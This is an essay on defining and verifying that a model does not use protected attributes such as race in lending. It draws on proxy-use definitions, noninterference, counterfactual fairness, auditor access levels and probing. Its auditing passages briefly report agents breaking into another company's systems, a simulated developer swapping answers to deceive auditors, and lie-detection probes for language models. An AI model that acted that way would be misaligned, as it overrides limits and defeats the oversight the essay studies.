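# What it means for a model to use information, and how non-use could be verified

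## What it could mean for a model to use information

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants on the basis of race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Lenders increasingly score applications with machine-learning models, programs whose behavior comes from patterns in past data rather than from rules that a person wrote. These lenders may have to show a regulator or a court that their model did not use an applicant's race. Employers may have to show the same about sex or age, and AI developers about anything a system should not base its output on. Whether they can do so depends on what "use" means. The word has at least three meanings, and a model can use information in one sense but not in another.

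The legal text does not specify which of these meanings applies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which implements the Act, lets a lender consider any information it has obtained, so long as it does not use the information "to discriminate against an applicant on a prohibited basis". The official comments add that a statistically sound credit-scoring system may include age as a variable, under certain conditions, but no other protected attribute (a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids certain decisions to be based). The rule also drops the older doctrine under which a neutral practice with unequal effects could itself violate the Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date. Disputes under the Act now depend more on whether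 the lender used race, or deliberately chose a neutral criterion as a proxy for it. This may not last, since the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association sued over the change on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

### Why deleting the race column does not settle the matter

Deleting the race column from the data prevents a model from reading race from that column, but other columns may carry the same information. In many American cities, zip code predicts race fairly well. This makes it a proxy, which is a permitted feature, or a quantity computed from permitted features, that reveals prohibited information. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) points out that, given enough input features, one can expect any protected class to be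 predictable from them.

To delete the proxies too, the lender would first have to know which columns they are, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes the definition of a racial proxy as far from obvious. Income correlates with race, but a lender has good reasons to want it. The same column can also serve different purposes. Datta and colleagues imagine two banks that hold the same data. One lends only in mostly white zip codes, and so sorts people by race, while the other picks its zip codes with no racial pattern.

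Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, built a hypothetical mortgage lender from Boston Federal Reserve loan data, simulated default rates, and concluded that excluding inputs gives only a "false hope" of a non-discriminatory algorithm. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, fitted models without sensitive attributes to 20,000 real applications from a digital lender in Southern Europe. The disparate-impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favorable outcomes by another's and equals 1 when the rates are equal, was 0.67 for a simple statistical model and 0.58 for a neural network that predicted default more accurately. Large gaps can therefore remain after sensitive attributes are removed, but they do not establish that either model reconstructed anyone's ethnicity, since ordinary differences in income or debt could produce the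 same gap.

### Some terms

A model's inputs are the facts it receives about one applicant, such as income, debts and zip code. Its weights are the numbers fixed by training, which stay the same for every applicant. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes from the inputs at its intermediate layers, so they change from one applicant to the next.

The population is the distribution of cases over which someone makes a claim about the model, for instance everyone who applied to this lender for a mortgage in 2026. The population matters because, even with the same model, a zip code can reveal race in a segregated city but almost nothing about it in a mixed one.

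A black-box auditor can submit inputs to the model and read its outputs. A white-box auditor can also inspect the weights and activations.

### Access, dependence and importance

A model has access to information if someone can recover it from the model's inputs or internal states by a stated class of methods. If a small classifier can recover applicants' race from the activations, the model has access to race. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* draws on a distinction from philosophy between the content of a representation (here, the applicant's race) and its vehicle (the pattern of activations that carries it). An auditor who finds the vehicle knows that the information is there, but not whether any later step of the computation uses it. For instance, a model could hold race in its input and multiply it by zero.

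An output depends on a piece of information if it would differ were that information different and stated other things stayed fixed. For a function f(x, y), Datta and colleagues call the input x influential if there are values x₁, x₂ and y such that f(x₁, y) ≠ f(x₂, y). The choice of what stays fixed determines what an audit tests. Changing the race recorded on a form while keeping the zip code the same tests the effect of the race field. If the auditor also changes the zip code, school and income, because a person of another race might have had different ones, the audit tests the combined effect of all these fields.

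An importance score measures how much a feature contributes to a model's outputs or accuracy. One common method shuffles the feature's values at random and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the score is an average, a lender could report a score near zero for race even if race affected some decisions. If changing race would reverse the decision for 10 applicants out of 10,000, the average effect would be tiny, but each of those ten would still have grounds for complaint.

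### Three copies of one bit

A very small model is enough to pull these notions apart. Let A be a protected bit, 0 or 1. The model receives three identical copies of it, X₁ = X₂ = X₃ = A, and outputs whichever value the majority of the copies have. For an applicant with A = 1:

| Change to the input | Copies | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Flip one copy | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Flip two copies | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
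| Flip all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

For A = 0 the table is the mirror image.

The model has complete access to A, since any single column reveals it. Yet flipping any one copy doesn't change the output for any applicant. An auditor who tests the columns one at a time will correctly find that none has an effect on its own, even though the model does nothing except output the protected bit. Flipping all three copies together always reverses the output. A score computed by altering one column at a time is zero for every copy, though other scoring methods give different results.

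Under Datta and colleagues' definition, each copy *is* influential, because the definition covers every combination of values. If the second copy is 1 and the third is 0, the first copy decides the result. But no applicant has that combination, because in the population the copies always agree. So the output depends on the first copy over all possible inputs, but not over the ones that occur.

Real data sets contain near copies of race, such as zip code, census tract and school, though seldom exact ones. An auditor who varies only one of these near copies may be repeating the single flip.

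### Why non-use is harder to show than use

If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single pair of applications that differ only in race but get different decisions proves that its decisions depend on race. Proving that they don't requires showing that both applications in every such pair in the range get the same decision. If an application has 30 yes-or-no fields besides race, there are 2³⁰ pairs to check, which is more than a billion.

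Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) state in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without additional assumptions. With the right assumption, a single comparison can be enough. If the auditor knows that the model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, then changing race moves every applicant's score by the same amount. One applicant whose score stays the same when only race is changed therefore proves that the weight on race is zero. Auditors cannot assume that a neural network works this way.

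The alternative is to test a sample of cases, which supports only a claim about rates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. It expresses a requirement on a model f as a function g, and f complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For non-use, g(f) could be the share of cases in which changing race changes the decision, minus a tolerated share η.

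The auditor must then presume either that the model complies or that it doesn't. Cen and Alur stress that if the auditor presumes compliance, a statistically significant result can overturn that presumption but never confirm it, so "we found no significant effect of race" may just mean that the lender tested too few cases. They add that this presumption rewards companies for handing over little data. Under the opposite presumption, the company has to show that the share lies below η, which gives it a strong reason to provide data.

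Random sampling from a large population can meet that burden if η is one in a thousand, but not if η is exactly zero. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 applications at random, changes the race on each, and finds that no decision changes. If the true share of decisions that would change were one in a thousand or more, the chance of finding none in the sample would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

### The parts of a complete non-use claim

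The claim "Our model does not use race" is therefore too vague to be true or false. A checkable claim of non-use has to specify five things.

1. The information. Race as the applicant entered it on a form is one thing, and race as anyone could infer it from the whole file is another.
2. The meaning of use: access, dependence or importance. For access the claim must name the methods that failed to recover the information, for dependence what stayed fixed, and for importance which score.
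3. The range of cases, which may be last year's applicants, next year's, or every input the model could accept. The three copies show how much can turn on this.
4. The tolerated amount, whether zero, one decision in a thousand, or some change in a score.
5. The system and its version. The comments to the CFPB rule warn that unequal treatment could enter where staff combine a score with their own discretion, so a claim about the model may not cover the lender's decision. Regulation B also requires lenders to revalidate scoring systems and adjust those that no longer predict risk, and an adjusted model is a new model.

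Here is a claim with all five parts: for mortgage applications of the kind this lender received in 2026, changing the recorded race and no other field changes the approval decision of scoring model 4.2 in fewer than one case in a thousand. The claim is precise and checkable, but it is also trivially true of any model without a race column, including one that rejects everybody from mostly Black zip codes. Precision makes it possible to see what a claim leaves out, but it does not make the claim strong.

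### What auditors can see

The access a company gives an outsider determines which of these claims the outsider can check. Casper and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. Black-box access lets the outsider query the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as output probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access to the model, including the ability to train it further. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

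Other writers use the same labels differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs and prompts but no access to the model's internals. White-box access in that paper includes the training data, which Cen and Alur usually exclude. Readers therefore learn little from a lender's report of a "white-box audit" unless the lender lists what the auditor saw.

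Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum, because training data, a training procedure or an architecture without its weights is compatible with many different finished models and so can't establish how the deployed one behaves. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. Casper and colleagues argue for more access, using the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to users' politics. Test answers that show no pandering are some reassurance, but the evidence would be stronger if no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether the user is conservative or liberal. That seems right, but a classifier may fail because it is weak, and one that succeeds shows only that the information is available to the model, not that the model's outputs depend on it.

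Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the information they received. When the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, access to the audited model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger auditing networks. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

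A second task gave the opposite result. The simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to detect these swaps. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the auditor did no better than chance, however many queries it had. Access to the raw score and the inner layers raised the detection measure by about 0.19 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The answers must therefore come from the deployed system for black-box audits to have the advantage Cen and Alur credited them with, that their results are sure to match the system's behavior in practice.

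More access does not ensure reliable detection either. When Goyal and colleagues trained auditing networks to detect lies by language models, those with full access averaged 0.99 on the same measure for the type of lie in the training data, but 0.67 for new types.

Outsiders rarely get to choose their level of access to a model. Companies' own teams may have white-box access while external researchers often work from outputs, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes deeper access for third parties as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standard levels, each combining model access with information about the model. It also calls for continued access to the same version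 after an update, because nobody can repeat a test without it. Access can be limited even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. Goyal and colleagues report that the three could not query the main model involved.

### The kinds of evidence

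Several kinds of evidence bear on non-use. Formal definitions and theorems specify what would count as dependence or as use through a proxy, and what follows from each. Decoding experiments test whether a model has access to the information. Researchers test for dependence by editing a model's internal states or changing its input and observing the output. Analysts also compute importance scores, and some models give reasons in words, though these reasons may not match the computation that produced the answer. Cryptographic proofs, withheld inputs and training records provide evidence about what a system received and which program ran. Courts have their own tests, including whether the decision would have been different without the protected attribute.

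## Formal definitions of dependence and of use through a proxy

One definition of non-use comes from computer security. On a computer that holds both secret and public files, nothing that happens to the secret files should affect what a user without clearance sees. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined this property precisely in *Security Policies and Security Models* and called it noninterference.

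They treat a computer as a machine that receives a sequence of commands from its users. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if deleting all of the first group's commands from any sequence never changes the output the second group sees. For instance, suppose the commands for creating, changing and deleting a certain file do not interfere with some user. If the file did not exist at the start, that user will find that it doesn't exist, no matter what anyone else has done.

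A credit model is simpler, because it takes one application and returns one decision. It can be written as f(a, x), where a is the race field and x is the rest of the application. The race field does not interfere with the decision if f(a, x) = f(a′, x) for all values of a, a′ and x. This condition is the exact negation of influence as Datta and colleagues define it. It requires no data about applicants and no theory of how race affects people's lives, but someone has to establish it for every possible input, either by checking them all or by a proof from the program itself. For neural networks, such a proof takes special verification methods.

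Goguen and Meseguer deliberately excluded the problem of someone inferring "unauthorized information from information which is authorized", which for a lender is the proxy problem.

If a model includes randomness, dependence on a feature can mean that changing the feature changes the output when the randomness is held fixed, or that it changes the probabilities of the outputs. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of a model that outputs P xor R, where P is a feature and R is a fair coin flip. (The xor of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.) For a given coin flip, changing P reverses the output. But the output is 1 half the time whatever P is, so an auditor who compares only probabilities will find no effect. If the output decides who gets a loan, changing P changes which applicants get one but not, on average, how many do. The applicants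 may care about that, so a claim that a randomized model doesn't use a feature should specify whether the randomness is held fixed.

### How often a change matters

Noninterference is all or nothing. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, put a number in its place. For each applicant, draw a new value of one input at random from the values in the population, leave the other inputs alone, and run the model again. The influence of input i is the probability that the decision changes:

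ι(i) = Pr( c(X₋ᵢUᵢ) ≠ c(X) )

Here c is the model, X is a random applicant's inputs, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same inputs with the i-th replaced by the random draw Uᵢ.

Their running example is a moving company whose hiring model takes an applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights as inputs. The model accepts 20% of women. An analyst replaces each woman's gender with a random value, and the number accepted stays the same. Randomizing lifting ability instead raises women's hiring by 20%. Gender correlates with the decisions, but the model relies on lifting ability, which a moving company has a good reason to consider.

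An influence of zero means that, for the applications that occur in the population, no value of the input that occurs there would change the decision. This is noninterference restricted to the population. Positive values are harder to interpret because a random draw often returns the value that was already there. Suppose a lender decides by race alone, and 1% of its applicants are Black and 99% are white. Flipping the race on every application would reverse every decision, but a random draw changes the recorded race only 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.98% of the time. The influence of race is therefore 0.0198, and the model would meet a requirement that this influence stay below 2%.

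Correlated inputs cause the same trouble as before: in the three-copies model, each copy of the protected bit has zero influence. Datta, Sen and Zick therefore also define the influence of a set of inputs, which the analyst replaces together with another person's values. If the bit is 1 for half the population, replacing all three copies this way changes the output half the time. But the analyst has to know which columns to replace together. (Shapley values, a kind of importance score, average over many such sets.)

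The method also works for quantities other than single decisions. An analyst can measure the gap between two groups' approval rates, scramble the zip codes, and measure the gap again. If the gap shrinks, zip code was producing part of it.

### Four banks

Nothing so far defines what it means to infer race from permitted inputs and then act on it. Datta and colleagues' paper on proxies approaches the problem through four imaginary banks in a segregated city. Zip codes w₁ and w₂ are white, and b₁ and b₂ are Black. Each applicant's interest in a loan is either high or low and is unrelated to race.

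| Bank | Who gets an offer | Changing only the race field changes decisions | Offer rates differ by race | Proxy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | White applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inferred use | Everyone in w₁ and w₂ | No | Yes | Yes |
| No use | Everyone in w₁ and b₁ | No | No | No |
| Masked use | High-interest applicants in w₁ and w₂, low-interest applicants in b₁ and b₂ | No | No | Yes |

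The masked bank wants white customers, and hides this preference by also making offers to people who will probably decline them. The rule in the table hides the preference completely. If half the applicants in each area have a high interest in an offer, both races get offers at the same rate, though most of the people who accept will be white. An auditor who changes the race field or compares offer rates finds no difference. Yet the bank works out whether each applicant lives in a white area, and its decision depends on this.

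To capture this, Datta and colleagues look inside the program. They split it into an intermediate computation, p₁, and the remainder, p₂, which takes the result of p₁ as one of its inputs. The program has proxy use of a protected attribute Z if some split meets two conditions:

- The result of p₁ is a proxy for Z. In the strict version, each determines the other with certainty over the population.
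- The result of p₁ influences the output of p₂, so that for some values of the other inputs, changing it changes the output.

In the masked bank, p₁ tests whether the zip code is b₁ or b₂. The bank that lends in w₁ and b₁ has no such part, because its test does not separate the races.

The definition requires that the proxy reveal race and that race reveal the proxy, so that it picks out only the part of an input that carries information about race. If only the last digit of a zip code reveals race, then only using that digit counts as proxy use. Tschantz finds the two-way requirement counterintuitive. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, a locker number reveals the user's sex, but sex does not reveal the locker number, so the number is not a proxy under the definition. Datta and colleagues replied that a program can compute the locker room from the number, and that the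 locker room is the proxy.

Real proxies are imperfect, and some have a negligible effect. The quantitative version therefore measures both conditions. For the association between an intermediate result P and the attribute Z, Datta and colleagues use normalized mutual information:

d(P, Z) = 1 − [H(P|Z) + H(Z|P)] / H(P, Z)

H(P, Z) is the uncertainty, in bits, about P and Z together, and H(P|Z) is the uncertainty about P that remains once Z is known. The association is 1 if P and Z determine each other and 0 if they are independent. The influence of P is the probability that the decision changes when the result of p₁ for one random applicant replaces the result for another. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some intermediate result has an association of at least ε and an influence above δ. If the masked bank has equal numbers of white and Black applicants, its zip-code test has an association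 of 1 and an influence of 1/2.

An input can reveal race completely and still have a low association with it. Suppose a city has 1,024 equally large zip codes, half of them entirely white and half entirely Black. A resident's zip code then reveals their race with certainty, but someone who knows only their race still has 512 zip codes to choose from. Nine of the 10 bits of uncertainty remain, so the association is only 0.1. A lender that reports a low association for its zip-code column therefore has not shown that the column conceals race. Datta and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately, because a one-way measure would rule out most models with many inputs.

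Their detection algorithm goes through every expression in a program, computes both numbers from a data set that includes the protected attribute, and lists the expressions that pass both thresholds. In one test, they removed gender from census records of about 48,000 people and trained a decision tree to predict who earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for a loan decision. The first question in the tree was about relationship status, which reveals most people's gender because its values include "husband" and "wife".

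A person still has to judge whether a proxy that the algorithm finds is acceptable. In a small set of Japanese credit applications, the tree first split applicants by whether they had a job. Employment status had an association of 0.020 with gender, four times that of the model's decisions as a whole, but a lender has an obvious reason to consider it. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) extends the definition to linear regression. Finding proxies then becomes an optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently, and the analyst can make allowance for an input with a business justification.

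### Why input-output behavior is not enough

An auditor who wants to apply this definition needs the program itself, and lenders may not want to hand it over. It would be convenient to have a definition that refers only to inputs, outputs and the population. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can have all of the following properties:

- **Explicit use.** If Z is an input and influences the output, the model uses Z.
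- **Preprocessing.** Suppose a model uses Z, and one of its inputs is perfectly predictable from the others. If the model computes that input from the others instead of reading it, it still uses Z.
- **Dummy.** Adding or removing an input that the model ignores makes no difference to whether it uses Z.
- **Independence.** If the model's inputs, taken together, are independent of Z, the model does not use Z.

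A proof similar to the one in the companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), uses only three bits. Let X and Z be independent fair coin flips, with Z protected, and let U = X xor Z. Any two of these bits determine the third, but knowing only one doesn't help predict either of the others.

1. Start with a model that reads U and Z and outputs U xor Z. Changing Z reverses the output, so by explicit use the model uses Z.
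2. Add X as an input that the model ignores. By the dummy property, it still uses Z.
3. Z always equals U xor X, so let the model compute Z that way instead of reading it. By preprocessing, it still uses Z. Its output is now U xor (U xor X), which is just X.
4. The model now ignores U, so remove U. By the dummy property, the remaining model, which reads X and outputs X, still uses Z.
5. But X is independent of Z, so by independence the model does not use Z. This is a contradiction.

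We have to drop at least one of the properties or let the definition depend on something besides behavior. Explicit use is perhaps the easiest to doubt. U is a mixture of X and Z, and the model in step 1 reads Z only to remove it from U, so its output is X for everyone. Someone who cares about who gets a loan could say this model doesn't use Z in any objectionable way, though anyone who thinks a lender should never look at race for any purpose will disagree.

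Datta and colleagues keep versions of all four properties and make the definition depend on how the program is written. The program "U xor (U xor X)" has proxy use because it contains the expression U xor X, which equals Z and influences the output. The program "X" gives the same output for every input but does not have proxy use, because it contains no such expression.

The verdict therefore depends on how the program is written. The masked bank could replace its test for Black zip codes with a list: in w₁, make offers to high-interest applicants; in w₂, make offers to high-interest applicants; in b₁, make offers to low-interest applicants; otherwise, make offers to low-interest applicants. Its decisions would not change, but no expression in the new program separates white areas from Black ones. If the four zip codes are equally common, the strongest association between race and any part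 of the program falls from 1 to 0.5, the same as the association between race and zip code. Any threshold between those two numbers would catch the original program and miss the list. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that an intentional adversary could subvert their method, and they assume that whoever runs the model cooperates.

The algorithm can also give an honest lender a wrong answer, because it examines one expression at a time. It can regroup the terms of a sum, so it will find a proxy made of x₁ and x₃ inside x₁ + x₂ + x₃, but it can miss many weak proxies in different parts of a program that together have a large effect. Neural networks often spread information over many numbers in this way, and Datta and colleagues say that writing one out in their language would produce a prohibitively large program. When the algorithm finds no proxy use, it means that no single expression, in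 this way of writing the model, passed the thresholds.

### What would have happened to the same person

Another approach relies on assumptions about the world instead of analyzing the program. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) ask whether an applicant would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group and everything affected by group membership had changed too. If race affects where people live, for example, changing the applicant's race also changes their zip code.

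Answering this requires a causal model, which consists of equations that give each observed variable in terms of its causes, plus background variables for causes that nobody observes. For one applicant, the calculation goes as follows. Infer the background variables from the applicant's actual data, set the protected attribute A to its other value, and recompute everything downstream of it. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every applicant with features x and attribute a, every other value a′ and every output y,

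P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | X = x, A = a).

Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Let A be 1 for people of that race and 0 for others, let G be aggressiveness, which the insurer can't observe, and let the preference for red be X = G + A. If the insurer sets prices by X, it charges people of that race one unit extra. If it sets them by X − A, which equals G, it charges everyone for aggressiveness alone.

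The insurer that prices by X satisfies noninterference because it does not use the race field, but its prices are not counterfactually fair. The insurer that prices by X − A is counterfactually fair but violates noninterference, because changing the race field alone changes the price. The two definitions disagree in the same way in the proof, where a model read Z in order to cancel it. The disagreement matters in practice because Regulation B keeps race out of scoring systems, so a lender could not subtract A as the second insurer does.

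People sometimes confuse counterfactual fairness with noninterference. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes counterfactual fairness as requiring the same decision when race differs and "all other attributes remain constant", which is noninterference for the race field. Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness holds constant only the things that race does not affect.

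They also prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not downstream of the protected attribute. In lending, few variables may qualify, since race can affect income, savings, address and credit history. The alternative is to estimate background variables such as G, but the accuracy of those estimates depends on the equations.

The equations are the main weakness. Kusner and colleagues take the causal model as given. Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that two causal models can match on all data and on the results of every experiment but still differ on which predictors are counterfactually fair. A lender and its critics could then accept every measurement and reach opposite conclusions. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021)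 notes that one must first choose which alternative worlds count, and some critics doubt that race is something one can switch at all.

Silva was replying to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022), which argues that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. Demographic parity requires only that both groups have the same approval rate, which anyone can check without a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter claim that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva answers that this rests on a misunderstanding, because demographic parity compares groups while counterfactual fairness concerns individuals.

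The masked bank example supports Silva on this point. The bank makes offers to both races at the same rate, so it satisfies demographic parity. But if race determines which area people live in and doesn't affect their interest in a loan, every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their race been different. Even if a modification could fix this, the bank as it stands is not counterfactually fair, and equal offer rates don't reveal the problem.

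### Permitted and forbidden paths

Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of race on a decision, including effects through income or education, which a lender or employer may have good reason to consider. Path-specific definitions forbid only some of these effects.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, apply this to language models that score résumés. Let Y₁ be the score a person would get with the protected attribute set to 1, Y₀ the score with it set to 0, and W the résumé contents that the attribute may affect. The total effect splits into two parts:

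- Total effect: E[Y₁] − E[Y₀]
- Direct effect: E[Y₁ with W as it would be under 0] − E[Y₀]
- Indirect effect: E[Y₁] − E[Y₁ with W as it would be under 0]

They then divide W into job qualifications (education and work experience) and demographic proxies (name and address). The indirect effect through qualifications counts as business necessity, and the indirect effect through proxies counts as redlining.

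This split depends partly on a convention. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 only to people with both long experience and a favored address. Everyone in one group has both, and nobody in the other group has either. If the analyst changes experience first and then address, the score rises only when address changes, so the analyst attributes the whole effect to address. In the reverse order, the analyst attributes it all to experience. Yu and colleagues average over the two orders, which assigns half the effect to each factor. The formula is reasonable, but if an employer reports that "half the gap is due to qualifications", that figure depends partly on the choice to average.

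Someone also has to decide which variables belong on which path, and Yu and colleagues describe their division as one plausible choice among several. An employer might argue that address matters because of commuting time, while a critic might argue that education reflects earlier discrimination. Real résumé collections also usually lack applicants' race and gender, so Yu and colleagues built theirs from population surveys, assuming that surnames depend only on race and first names only on gender and age.

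Effects along different paths can also cancel. Tschantz considers a model that adds two features, P and X₁, in a population where P's effect through X₁ cancels its direct effect on the output. Changing P while holding X₁ fixed changes the output, so P has influence, but its total effect is zero. The reverse happens in a model that reads only X₁, where X₁ is a copy of P. Changing P while holding X₁ fixed then does not change the output, but the total effect of P is large, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

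Chockler and Halpern (2021), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, describe what a regulator would have to do to certify a bank's model. The regulator lists the sensitive variables and their causes, such as the applicant's religion and the parents' religion, and approves some "allowed" variables, such as salary. The model is fair if changing the sensitive variables while holding the allowed variables at their actual values never changes a decision. This must hold for each applicant, whereas *PopResume* uses average effects.

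The result depends heavily on which variables are allowed, sometimes in odd ways. In one of their examples, women have low salaries and low impulsivity, men have high salaries and high impulsivity, and the bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everyone. With no allowed variables, the model counts as fair. If the regulator allows salary, the test is whether the bank would still approve a woman who became a man but kept her low salary. Her impulsivity would become high and the bank would reject her, so the model counts as unfair even though it approves every applicant.

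An allowed variable can also encode a forbidden one. Chockler and Halpern imagine a bank that converts salaries into its own units and sets the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women, so that a salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The bank can then decide entirely by gender using salary, which the regulator has approved. To catch this, the regulator has to know how the bank computes every input.

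The regulator tests whether inputs that are not on the allowed list reveal more about a sensitive variable, beyond some threshold, than the allowed inputs do. Chockler and Halpern admit that the bank may have better machine learning than the regulator, and so may find a correlation that the regulator misses.

Checking fairness over all possible inputs is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. But for one actual applicant, the regulator only has to try the few possible combinations of sensitive values. Chockler and Halpern conclude that certification is practical when limited to people who actually apply.

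### Why the model uses the proxy

All of these definitions leave out why a feature is useful to the model. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result correlates with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anemia relies on it. It seems odd to call this proxy discrimination, however strong the correlation, because the allele predicts the disease directly rather than through its correlation with race.

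The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, whose definition Tschantz examines, call the use of a feature proxy discrimination only if the feature is useful *because* it tracks the protected attribute. This suggests a statistical test. If zip code predicts default only through race, it should not predict default among people of the same race, whereas the sickle-cell test would still predict anemia among them.

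An auditor can also train the model with and without the protected attribute and compare the weight each version gives the suspect feature. If the weight is lower when the attribute is included, the feature was probably a proxy for it. But this test can mislead when two features predict equally well. For example, ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, gives two identical features a weight of about 0.5 each, but gives either one a weight of about 1 if the other is missing. Either feature will therefore look like a proxy for the other, and the auditor can tell which one matters only from knowledge of the subject.

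Tschantz compares these and several other meanings of proxy discrimination, some based on correlation, some on causation and some on intent, and does not choose among them. Tschantz thinks that trying to define the term precisely, in order to detect and eliminate proxy discrimination, will either produce an artificially narrow definition or prohibit almost all classification.

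## Evidence from decoding: what information is available to the model

An auditor with white-box access to a lender's neural network can run applications through it, save the activations, and train a second program to predict each applicant's race from them. Researchers call this decoding. If the second program succeeds, the network has access to information about race, but the result depends heavily on which program the auditor chose.

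### Why access depends on the reader

Mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, does not account for how much computation it takes to extract information. I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to any real reader.

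Processing data cannot add mutual information either. This is the data processing inequality, I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t. A network's activations are a function of its input, so they can't contain more information about race than the application does. If every application produces different activations at every layer, each layer contains exactly as much of this information as the application, whatever the network does. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) note in *Probing artificial neural networks* that neuroscientists sometimes call this problem "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough program could identify objects from activity in the retina, but that doesn't mean the retina recognizes objects.

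Xu and colleagues therefore put a limit on the reader. Let V be a class of predictors, for instance all linear ones. Each predictor f takes X and assigns a probability to every value of Y. The uncertainty left for the best predictor in the class is

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(Y|X) ]

and the usable information is the amount by which X reduces that uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

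Here H_V(Y) is the uncertainty left for predictors that do not see X. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose an application has two columns, C₁ and C₂, which are independent fair coin flips, and a protected bit A is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The columns together determine A, so their mutual information with A is 1 bit. Now suppose the reader is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability. Neither column correlates with A, so the reader's best option under this measure is to give everyone a probability of 50%, and the usable information is 0. If the network's first layer computes whether the columns differ, the same reader can predict A directly from the activations, and the usable information is 1 bit. The network has made A available to a simpler reader without adding to the information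 in the application.

### Training and testing a probe

The second program is usually a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off activations. To test for race, the analyst runs several thousand applications through the unaltered network and records the activations at one layer along with each applicant's race. The analyst trains the probe on some of these records, measures how well it predicts race on the rest, and repeats this for other layers. Some papers report accuracy, while others report the AUC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

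The probe's score needs a baseline, because zip code alone may already reveal race. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that training one probe on the baseline and one on the activations, then subtracting their scores, fails when the baseline and the activations contain different parts of the information.

Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, explains the problem with a sentence whose words a probe must label as nouns, verbs and so on. A probe that sees each word out of context gets 75% right, and fails where a word like "record" has its less common role. A second representation encodes only those exceptions, so a probe on it gets 25%. Subtraction gives −50 points, which makes the representation look worthless. But a probe that sees both gets everything right. Conditional probing therefore measures

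performance(baseline and activations together) − performance(baseline alone)

which is 25 points here. A lender could use zip code as the baseline and find out whether the activations make race any easier to predict for someone who already has the zip code.

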